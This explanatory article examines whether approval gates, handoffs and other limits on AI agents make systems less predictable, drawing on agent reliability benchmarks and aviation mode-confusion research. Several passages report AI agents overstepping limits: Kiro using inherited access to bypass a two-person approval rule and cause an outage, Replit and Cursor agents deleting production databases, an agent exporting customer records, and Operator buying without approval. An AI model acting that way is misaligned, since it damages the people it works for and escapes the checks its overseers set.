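# Can restricting an AI agent's autonomy make its behavior less predictable?

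## Autonomy and the ways of restricting it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, taking actions such as running code or making purchases. Its developers and users can let it work through a whole task alone or require it to stop, ask or hand over control along the way. People usually expect these restrictions to make an agent more predictable, since a person sees what is coming and can refuse it. Research on pilots and drivers gives some reason to doubt this. People who take turns with a machine can lose track of what it is doing, and a machine that has to wait for a person is subject to that person's delays.

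Suppose an airline cancels a flight and the traveler tells an agent to rebook. In the first run, the agent works alone, with the airline login and a stored card. Within four minutes, it finds a seat on a 7:10 flight the next morning, pays the $60 fare difference and sends the confirmation.

In the second run, the same agent must ask about preferences and get approval before it pays. It finds the 7:10 seat and asks whether such an early departure is acceptable. The traveler is in a meeting and answers fifty minutes later, and by then the seat is gone. The agent searches again and proposes a connection, which the traveler approves on a phone without noticing that the layover is 35 minutes. Then the airline's site requires a new login. The traveler takes over the browser, logs in and changes the seat. When the agent resumes, the page no longer matches the one it left.

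Before the first run, the traveler could be fairly sure of having some ticket within minutes, and before the second, they could be sure that the agent would spend no money without approval, but neither run offered both assurances.

Real products work much like the second run. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a browsing agent that asks the user to take over to enter passwords and card details, asks for approval before submitting an order, and declines some tasks, such as banking transactions. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a later OpenAI product, which the user can also interrupt or stop at any point. OpenAI has since retired that product too. Its replacement, ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026 and asks before making bookings or payments, according to the software vendor Spur.

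### Autonomy, capability and authority

Some researchers define an agent more broadly than others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines it as any AI system with tools that let it act, such as running code. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perceive, reason with some autonomy and act toward a user's goals, and applies this definition broadly enough to include companion chatbots.

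Autonomy is the harder word. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". On that definition the developer settles it. Anthropic's researchers treat it as a characteristic of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product produce together. Their data on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, show why the difference matters. Newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The product was the same, and its default at the time was to ask before each action. (Anthropic has since made automatic mode the default, as Unless' *Approval is not oversight*, a vendor's blog post, reports.)

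Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, warns that a system's behavior at run time may show more or less autonomy than its designers specified. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes the most common way this happens with agents, which is that human approvals are a formality and the agent therefore has more autonomy than the policy states. For predicting what an agent will do, the useful definition of autonomy is therefore how much the agent decides and does between points where a person is involved.

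Capability is what an agent could accomplish if nothing restricted it. Feng and colleagues note that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this distinction. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, without the jumps at each new model release that one would expect if capability alone were driving it. The mix of users and tasks was also changing, so the figures are only suggestive.

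Authority is what the agent has permission to do, including which accounts it can open, how much it can spend and what it can delete. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision, which has a lot of autonomy and almost no authority. They call authority "agency" and include in it the tools an agent can use. An agent can also end up with more authority than anyone intended. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it took on a bug fix in December 2025. That access let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

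A handoff is a transfer of control over a task between machine and person, or between two operators. Each part of a handoff can fail separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring whether the agent hands over at the right moments, how long the person takes to acknowledge the handoff and then to reach competent control, what information is transferred, whether the state of the task is preserved, and what the agent does during the delay. In the flight case, the traveler took over the browser without difficulty. The problem arose when control returned to the agent, which had no record of the seat change.

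### Five kinds of restriction

With a fixed limit, a human decides before the task begins. The traveler caps the fare difference at $100 and names two acceptable airlines, and nobody needs to be reachable after that. Some of the clearest examples are military and involve no AI. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper, ship-defense weapons from the 1970s. Once a crew activates one, it engages anything that matches a preset profile of approach angle and speed, including friendly craft. Schraagen separates "mission autonomy", the human task of deciding what a system should do and within which constraints, from "platform autonomy", what the machine then does by itself. A fixed limit applies to mission autonomy and can leave platform autonomy unchanged.

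In software, the effect of a limit depends largely on what enforces it. A sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which parts of the outside world the agent can affect, blocks an action regardless of the agent's reasoning. A prohibition typed into the prompt does not, by itself, block an action. Wang and colleagues describe it as a request that the agent weighs against other requests, and they cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a customer's production database during an explicit freeze on changes.

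At an approval gate, the agent proposes an action and must wait for a person to approve it. If the person is away, the work stops. In a variant, the person has a limited time to veto the action, and the agent goes ahead if they don't. The two look similar on a product page, but a traveler who misses the request during a meeting ends up with no booking under the first and a paid ticket under the second.

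With handoff on uncertainty, the agent itself decides when to stop. It works until it meets something it cannot settle, then passes the decision or the whole task to a person. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude Code stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Requests for approval made up 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, as one would want. But the user cannot predict when it will stop, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may be stopping at the wrong moments.

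A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. The distinction goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) shows how one car can combine the two. If the steering wheel applies gentle guiding forces while the driver steers, the driver and the car share control of the steering. If adaptive cruise control is also on, the driver has traded control of the speed to the car. Both are forms of partial autonomy. Software agents rarely offer anything as tightly coupled as a guiding wheel. The closest equivalent is a plan or document that the agent and user both edit, with the user free to take over any part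 of the work.

The last approach is to let the agent proceed unless a person monitoring it interrupts. Experienced users of Claude Code tended to move toward this approach. They approved fewer individual actions than new users but interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's researchers take this as a sign of active monitoring, though they acknowledge that experienced users may just have been attempting harder tasks. This approach also requires that the agent be slow enough, and the stop button good enough, for the person to interrupt in time.

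### Autonomy scales, and what a single number leaves out

Sheridan and Verplank also produced the best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined this scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by asking which functions to automate as well as how far. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Feng and colleagues based their scale for AI agents on the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The observer has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

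The scales are useful, but a single level on any of them leaves out a good deal. In the second run, the agent searched for flights by itself, consulted the traveler on timing, needed approval to pay, and handed over control at the login page, so its level depends on which of these steps one looks at. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry likewise assigns one product to levels 2, 3 and 4 of the five-role scale at once. Two agents can also share a level but have different restrictions. If one asks before it spends money and the other asks before it opens a web page, a person who knows only that both need approval knows very little about what either will do without asking.

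Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects more fundamentally that a single scale from human control to automation builds in a trade-off that need not exist. He puts the two on separate axes, since a highly automated device can leave its user in control, as a modern camera does, or give its user no say, as an airbag does. Shneiderman also cites a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board, which judged levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. The same board tied its own definition of autonomy to "a particular action of a system", as quoted in Bornstein (2015), *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. That wording suggests it is better to ask which actions a system has autonomy over than what level of autonomy it has.

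### The argument that restriction can backfire

The case for thinking that less autonomy can mean less predictability has four premises.

1. What matters is the behavior of the whole system: the machine, the people who supervise it and the rules for passing control between them.
2. Some restrictions add modes (settings under which the same input produces different behavior), handoffs and waits to that system.
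3. Modes, handoffs and waits bring uncertainty of their own.
4. The uncertainty they add can exceed the uncertainty that limiting the machine removes.

The argument depends on its first premise more than it seems to. For someone who cares only about what the agent does without permission, a working approval gate is an improvement almost by definition. But the traveler wants to know which flight the agent will book and when, and that depends on how and when the traveler answers the approval requests in their inbox.

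On the second premise, Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation "changes human activity and can impose new coordination demands on the human operator". The premise covers only some restrictions because others, such as a spending cap, involve no handoff or wait. Evidence from aviation and driving supports the third premise. De Winter and colleagues list loss of mode awareness, where a person no longer knows which functions of the machine are active, among the persistent pitfalls of traded control. Schraagen notes that sudden transitions of control are a known source of "automation surprises".

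The fourth premise is about quantities, and it could be false even if the other three are true. A gate that adds an hour of uncertainty about timing but removes a real chance of a ruinous purchase is probably worthwhile, at least for a traveler who can wait. How to weigh these effects depends on how one measures predictability and for whom.

### The case for human checks

A plausible opposing view is that each human check cuts off a range of machine behavior that nobody foresaw. An agent that picks its own steps has far more possible actions than its designers can list. Human failings are much more familiar. People answer late, skim, and approve things they should have read. Designers can plan for a late answer much more easily than for an action nobody has thought of.

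In several of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, a check would clearly have helped. A coding agent running in the Cursor editor deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in roughly nine seconds while doing a routine task. At a financial services firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records without needing approval after someone phrased the request as routine administration. A journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. OpenAI had said that Operator should ask before submitting an order, so the purchase shows both that an approval step is needed and that it can fail.

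The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also supports restricting autonomy, in general terms. It says that barring an agent from posting to the internet or editing files can prevent harm from unexpected actions, and that human involvement is important where wrong decisions do serious damage. It adds that human oversight is often impractical and that people tend to trust the machine too much. A study of pilots, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), offers some experimental support. When the computer found and identified targets but the pilot decided whether to fire, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. The result concerns human alertness, which is only one part of predictability, but it is evidence against the idea that partial autonomy necessarily makes the person less alert.

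The two sides disagree most sharply over whether a gate only removes options. A gate can lead to outcomes that the agent would not have produced alone. This is so even though each action a gated agent takes is one it could have taken without the gate, as defenders of checks can point out. In the second run, a late answer and a careless yes led to the tight connection, while the agent working alone would have chosen the 7:10.

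One well-documented case is enough to show that restricting an agent's autonomy can make its behavior less predictable. Showing that it usually does would require comparing the same agents on the same tasks, with and without the restriction, over a fair sample of real uses. Incident collections cannot provide such comparisons. Wang and colleagues coded 453 of their 695 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high, and found all twelve of their kinds of failure in both groups. But they stress that these counts reflect what people reported, and many of the low-autonomy cases are chatbots in ordinary conversation, with no approval gate or handoff rule involved. A single good counterexample would also refute the opposing claim that human checks never add more uncertainty than they remove, but not the weaker claim that they rarely do.

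## What it means for a system to be predictable

Predictability is how well a particular observer can forecast what a system will do from the information they have. In the flight example, the traveler operates the agent and knows their own calendar, so they can predict that a request sent during a meeting will wait for an hour. A bystander, such as a colleague who wants to know when the traveler lands, sees only that some confirmations arrive within minutes and others take most of the afternoon. An auditor who reviews the employer's bookings once a year knows nothing about tomorrow's flight but can forecast fairly well how many bookings will stall next year.

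Observers also have to decide what they want to predict and how far ahead. The traveler may be confident of having a ticket by tonight without being able to predict any of the pages the agent will open. Predicting the outcome is often enough. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predictable AI as a research area, notes that people use generative AI partly for its surprising output. It recommends forecasting whether the result will be good or safe, rather than the individual steps.

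The same paper gives a formal definition. Take a set of forecasting methods that the observer can afford, given limits on data and computing power, and a time horizon. Each method uses the history so far to assign probabilities to an outcome, such as whether a car will arrive safely. A scoring rule then penalizes each forecast according to how far it was from what happened. The system's unpredictability is the average penalty of the best method in the set:

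unpredictability = minimum, over the available forecasters, of the expected penalty

The same system can be more or less predictable depending on the forecaster, the history and how far ahead the forecast looks. The paper illustrates this with six self-driving cars that all have the same average success rate, 62.5%, so a passenger could not use that rate to tell them apart. For one car, success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a forecaster who knows only that can predict it well. For two others, the forecaster needs to know about both the bends and the fog. For the last two, success follows no simple pattern even when both are known.

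Some uncertainty remains for every observer, however much they know. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty, to distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which more information would remove. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast of heads is 0.7, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

How predictable a system feels is a poor guide to how well people can predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed people how a simple program had labeled 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to guess its labels for new reviews. Some participants saw a version that added random noise to its word scores. They guessed significantly worse than people who saw the version without noise, but they did not rate the program as significantly less predictable. Across all 200 participants,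 the correlation between these ratings and correct guesses was only 0.05, although a statistical model that accounted for other factors found a modest link.

In a separate test with colored shapes and meaningless labels, people did notice differences in predictability. Schuff and colleagues suspect that with the reviews, participants relied on their own reading of each sentence and mistook it for knowledge of the program. The noisy versions had only 25 participants each, and a review classifier is much simpler than an agent. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask users whether an approval gate makes their agent more predictable.

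### Properties that predictability resembles

An agent that always refuses is perfectly predictable, because its user knows what it will do whatever they ask. Under the formal definition, a system that always produces the worst possible outcome has zero unpredictability, as does one that always produces the best. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends balancing predictability against the quality of results.

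Consistency is how similar a system's behavior or results are when someone repeats the same task under the same conditions. An agent that always fails is consistent. So is an agent that always books the last flight on the second page of results, but a user who doesn't know this pattern can't predict its choice. Conversely, individual tosses of a fair coin are inconsistent, but anyone can predict that a thousand tosses will give about 500 heads.

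A reliable system does its intended job dependably, over a stated period and under stated conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure and supporting evidence. An agent that always refuses is easy to predict but unreliable, because it never does its job. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) also separates reliability from predictability, since reliability concerns whether a system fails, and a system can fail predictably. Pan and colleagues count stopping to ask for help as reliable behavior if the agent has detected a gap in its own reasoning, though a traveler who needed a ticket by noon may count it as a failure.

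Predictability is different from safety, which concerns harm. A script that deletes a company's database every night at two is disastrous even though it is predictable. Predicting the deletion improves safety only if someone disables the script in time. An agent that acts at random is unpredictable, but it is safe if it runs in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it.

A person controls a system to the extent that they can stop it, reject its decisions and correct its behavior. Once a bank schedules a payment it will not cancel, the customer can predict the payment but no longer control it. An agent with a good stop button is controllable even if nobody knows what it will do next, though its user then has little idea when to press the button. An approval gate gives the traveler direct control over the payment. It makes the booking more predictable only to the extent that the traveler can foresee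 when the approval request will come and how they will answer it.

Predictability is different from correctness, which is whether the result is right. An agent that reads every date in the American order will book March 4 when a British user types 3/4 and means April 3. The booking is wrong, but anyone who knows how the agent reads dates can predict the error. Another agent may find a cheap and convenient route that no one had considered, which is correct but unexpected.

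Wrong results can themselves be more or less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average when it repeats the task. If variance makes up none of the error, the model makes the same mistakes every time. The researchers generally ran each task at least 30 times, using science questions, general-knowledge questions and coding problems. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on a single question, longer runs had less consistent errors than shorter ones, at about the same accuracy. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones,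 though the latter trend was noisy.

These results somewhat support restricting autonomy, since an agent's behavior might vary less if it works independently for shorter stretches. Hägele and colleagues did not test whether stopping to ask a person reduces that variation.

### Measuring consistency and self-knowledge

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for agents. The four that bear most directly on predictability each run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

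For outcome consistency, the researchers run each of T tasks several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

A task that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, and so does a task that fails in all five. One failure in five lowers the score to 0.36, and two lower it to 0.04. The original formula gave zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results site, explains the correction, which makes the preprint's consistency figures out of date.

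The other three measures use the agent's confidence. After each task, the agent rates its confidence c that it succeeded, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Calibration compares the two in groups of tasks with similar confidence:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |average y − average c|

Here n is the number of tasks in a group and N is the total number of tasks. An agent scores 1 if it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels.

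Discrimination is about telling successes from failures. It takes every possible pair of one success and one failure:

discrimination = (pairs in which the success had the higher confidence) / (all such pairs)

An agent that assigns its confidence at random scores about 0.5. The Brier score combines both qualities by averaging the squared error of the confidence ratings:

Brier score = 1 − (1/T) Σ (c − y)²

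Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help distinguish its failures from its successes. Its Brier score is 0.79, which is 1 minus the 0.21 from the coin example. An agent that always fails and always reports zero confidence gets perfect scores for outcome consistency, calibration and the Brier score. Its discrimination is undefined because there are no successes to compare with the failures.

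Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall measure of "predictability", by which they mean how well the agent can judge its own likelihood of failure. This is narrower than an observer's ability to predict what the agent will do. The agent also gives its rating after finishing the work, when it can review everything it did. The traveler can use the rating to decide whether to double-check a booking, but not to predict which flight the agent will choose.

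### Fifteen models, five runs per task

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the validation set of GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers used 26 of its airline tasks after discarding 24 that contained errors. Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load.

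Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On Princeton's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so on open-ended tasks the newer models' confidence matches their success rate more closely but is no better at distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones.

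Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. Part of the explanation may be that the formula also gives a high score to an agent that fails a task on every run. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time.

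Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports that the model, from March 2024, succeeds 20.5% of the time on the airline tasks, with an outcome consistency of 0.761. Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page reports that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, succeeds 79.5% of the time on the same tasks, with a consistency of 0.829. Claude 3 Haiku is nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5, even though it usually fails.

Outcome consistency also determines how accurately a forecaster who knows each task's success rate can predict outcomes. For a task with success rate p, the forecaster's expected squared error is p(1 − p). Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the forecaster's Brier score for an agent with outcome consistency C is 1 − (1 − C)/4. The table's last row uses this formula, and the row above it uses the overall success rates.

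| Basis of the forecast | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own confidence | 0.380 | 0.844 |
| The agent's overall success rate | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| The agent's success rate on each task | 0.940 | 0.957 |

An observer who knew only that Claude 3 Haiku succeeds about a fifth of the time would forecast its results far better than the model judges them afterward. GPT-5.5 judges its own results only slightly better than an observer who knew only its overall success rate would forecast them. For both models, an observer who has watched each task before does best, though the last row somewhat overstates that observer's accuracy because each success rate comes from only a few runs.

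The study acknowledges that it covers two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. It is also limited as evidence about restricted autonomy because the customers in τ-bench are simulated and always available, so the scores leave out the variation that a real person adds.

### When the machine and the whole system diverge

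The law of total variance gives a way to include that person. Let X be the time a task takes, and let I be a fact that an observer may or may not know. Then:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | I)] + Var(E[X | I])

The first term is the average variance that remains for an observer who knows I. The second is the variance in the expected time as I changes, which only an observer who does not know I faces. This resembles the division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, whose variances add up to the total, as Schuff and colleagues note.

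In an example with invented numbers, an agent working alone takes 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. With an approval gate, it averages 10 minutes when the approver is present, which is 80% of the time, and 40 minutes when the approver is away. The standard deviation is 1 minute in both gated cases, perhaps because the gate rules out some of the slower routes the agent would have tried.

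The first term is 1² = 1. The second comes from two averages 30 minutes apart and equals 0.8 × 0.2 × 30² = 144. The overall standard deviation is √(1 + 144) = √145, or about 12 minutes.

An observer who knows whether the person is present faces a standard deviation of 1 minute, half of what it was when the agent worked alone. For everyone else, it has risen from 2 minutes to about 12. The whole system has therefore become less predictable, even though the agent itself has become more so. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of resource consistency, which for time alone equals exp(−standard deviation/mean), falls from 0.82 to 0.47.

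The result also holds for delays much shorter than 30 minutes. If the person is present 80% of the time, any average delay above about 4.3 minutes leaves the uninformed observer worse off than before. With a 30-minute delay, the person would have to be present about 99.7% of the time to avoid this. If the person were never present, the standard deviation would drop back to 1, and every task would take about 40 minutes. How long people actually take to respond has to be established from evidence on waiting.

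However, the conclusion can change with the measure used. If times follow a bell curve in each case, the middle half of all runs spans about 2.7 minutes without the gate and about 2 minutes with it, because most runs happen while the person is present. By that measure, the gate makes even the whole system more predictable. For a bystander with a 20-minute deadline, the gate makes the system less predictable, since the agent alone almost never misses the deadline and the gated system misses it one time in five. The auditor faces less uncertainty, because if absences are independent, about 200 of every 1,000 tasks will wait, give or take 13.

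The same arithmetic applies to cost, or to the spread of results in multi-turn tests, but the answer may be different. If the agent alone would make a ruinous purchase once in fifty runs and the gate reliably prevents it, the traveler's spending becomes more predictable even though the ticket's arrival becomes less so.

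## Mode confusion

A person operating a machine often most needs to know which mode it is in, just as the observer in the approval-gate example most needed to know whether the approver was present. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a remote control that works a television, a stereo, a VCR and a cable box. A viewer presses the VCR button, starts a film and then presses mute when the phone rings. Nothing happens, because the remote is still in VCR mode and mute works only in TV mode. The remote has no display, so the viewer has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

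### Error, awareness and surprise

Pressing mute in VCR mode is a mode error, an action that suits one mode when the device is in another. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) defines mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses "automation surprise" for situations in which a crew does not expect what the automation does or fails to do. Mode confusion is a consequential false belief about which mode a machine is in or about to enter, and it causes many of these errors and surprises.

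Each can occur without the others. A pilot can lose track of the mode during quiet cruise and work it out again without making an error, and a failed sensor can surprise a crew that knows which mode is active.

A mode error can also go unnoticed until it is too late to prevent an accident. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) recounts that the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where the same 3.3 on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute.

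### Pilots and the flight management system

Researchers first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user told them to. Sarter and Woods argued that this work no longer fitted the airliners of the time. A flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff to landing, also changes mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or to keep it from flying at an unsafe speed. The system gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude.

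Sarter and Woods collected pilots' accounts of surprises and watched pilots train for the new cockpits, then ran an experiment. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had considerable experience flying the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. The trip combined routine tasks with rare events, and the researchers asked the pilots questions during quiet stretches.

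Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse with rare events. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out this step, and one of the four who included it did not know what it was for. Eight pilots, five of them experienced, engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. When the simulator cut the radio signal that guides the final descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display. The only sign of the failure was that some of the display's markings had disappeared.

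Sarter and Woods chose these events because they expected trouble, so the failure rates do not measure how often pilots get confused in ordinary service. Several of the tests measured what pilots could explain, which may differ from what they would do. No group flew the same trip with more or less automation, so the experiment cannot show that partial autonomy confuses pilots more than the alternatives do.

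A larger survey found similar gaps in pilots' knowledge. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain five events in which a properly working autopilot did something unexpected. They analyzed 178 questionnaires. Every pilot received the question about takeoff, and half received each of the other four.

| Event | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
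|---|---|
| Aircraft overshoots the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot selects a lower altitude | 49% |
| Aircraft does not turn just after takeoff | 48% |
| Aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Aircraft misses the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

Mauro and colleagues attribute the differences to the complexity of the automation. The first event is easy to understand because a pilot flying by hand could overshoot the beam for the same reasons as the autopilot. The last two depend on calculations that the flight computer does not display. The researchers ranked the events' complexity by their own judgment and did not measure it separately. The quality of pilots' explanations was not related to their flight experience or the source of their automation training. But pilots who rated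 the flight management system as more predictable explained the events better, so their ratings were more informative than those in the restaurant-review study.

### How a pilot loses track

Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just received a command, the pilot doesn't fully understand the automation, and the cockpit gives weak feedback about what the automation is doing. The 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore involved all three conditions.

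During the descent, the pilot selected a lower altitude, which usually only gives the autopilot a new target. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target, and the autopilot had already begun leveling off. In that phase, the selection activated a mode called open descent, which sets the engines to idle and ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. This was an indirect mode change, since the pilot had not asked for a new mode.

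Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to the old target and so had no reason to expect a change. A pilot who expects no change is unlikely to watch the mode display closely. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

The rule "selecting an altitude sets a target" works well enough that a pilot can follow it for years without trouble. Pilots tend to rely on a few modes they know well, so they rarely meet the cases where their rules fail, and the gaps in their knowledge persist. One participant in the simulator experiment said afterward, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that surveys understate the problem because pilots can't report gaps they don't know they have.

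Feedback often comes too late to help. According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off, rather than from the mode display. Pilots were still reporting problems with descent modes in 2007. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes a Boeing 757 captain whose first officer had selected a descent mode that gave "no protection for subsequent altitude restrictions on the approach".

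### Comparing the machine with the pilot's beliefs

Computer scientists can search for mode confusion before anyone flies the aircraft. They describe the machine as a state machine, a list of states with rules for which events lead from one to another. They write a second state machine for what the operator believes. Then they feed both the same events and look for any reachable state in which the two differ in an important way. If the number of states is finite, a program can check them all.

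*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies this method to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. On the MD-88, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, for example at a fixed vertical speed. A separate capture setting tells the autopilot to level off at a selected altitude. When the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot simultaneously turns the capture setting off and switches to another pitch mode, called altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off smoothly.

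In the incident, air traffic control told the crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain selected that altitude, which turned the capture setting on. At about 4,000 feet, the captain pressed a button to hold a constant airspeed during the climb. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched to altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain adjusted the vertical speed, which took the autopilot out of altitude capture. The capture setting was already off, so the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft passed that altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet. The captain's explanation was wrong, since the capture setting had been on until moments earlier.

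Rushby's model of the pilot contains one simple belief, that once the capture setting is on, it stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. The pilot and the autopilot agree as long as this condition holds:

pilot believes the climb has a limit = (capture setting is on) or (pitch mode is altitude capture)

The program found a sequence that breaks the condition in 0.24 seconds.

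| Event | Pitch mode | Capture setting | Pilot believes the climb has a limit | Climb has a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Off | No | No |
| Pilot turns capture on | Vertical speed | On | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | Yes | No |

After the third event, the pilot's mental model leaves out the altitude capture mode but still predicts the aircraft's behavior correctly. The prediction becomes wrong if the pilot selects another climb mode, either vertical speed or constant airspeed, in the short time before the aircraft levels off. The only warning is that a word disappears from the mode display, much like the markings that vanished in Sarter and Woods's experiment.

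Repairing the design took several attempts. Leveson and Palmer had earlier suggested leaving the capture setting on until the autopilot began to hold an altitude. When Rushby tested this, the program found a new disagreement: a pilot who paused the climb by selecting altitude hold would unknowingly turn the capture setting off. He reversed that part of the change, and the program found another disagreement. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time during altitude capture would expect the climb to continue, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and the program found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states.

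Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture setting could flip at any time. This caused many errors, which stopped when he added a light that showed whether the setting was on and had the pilot check it before every action.

He says he does not know whether his model matches the real autopilot. What the pilot believes is also a plausible guess, so the method can find ways for a pilot to become confused but can't show how often this happens. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of such methods by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, likewise describes the proofs as being about "an appropriately scaled model" of a system.

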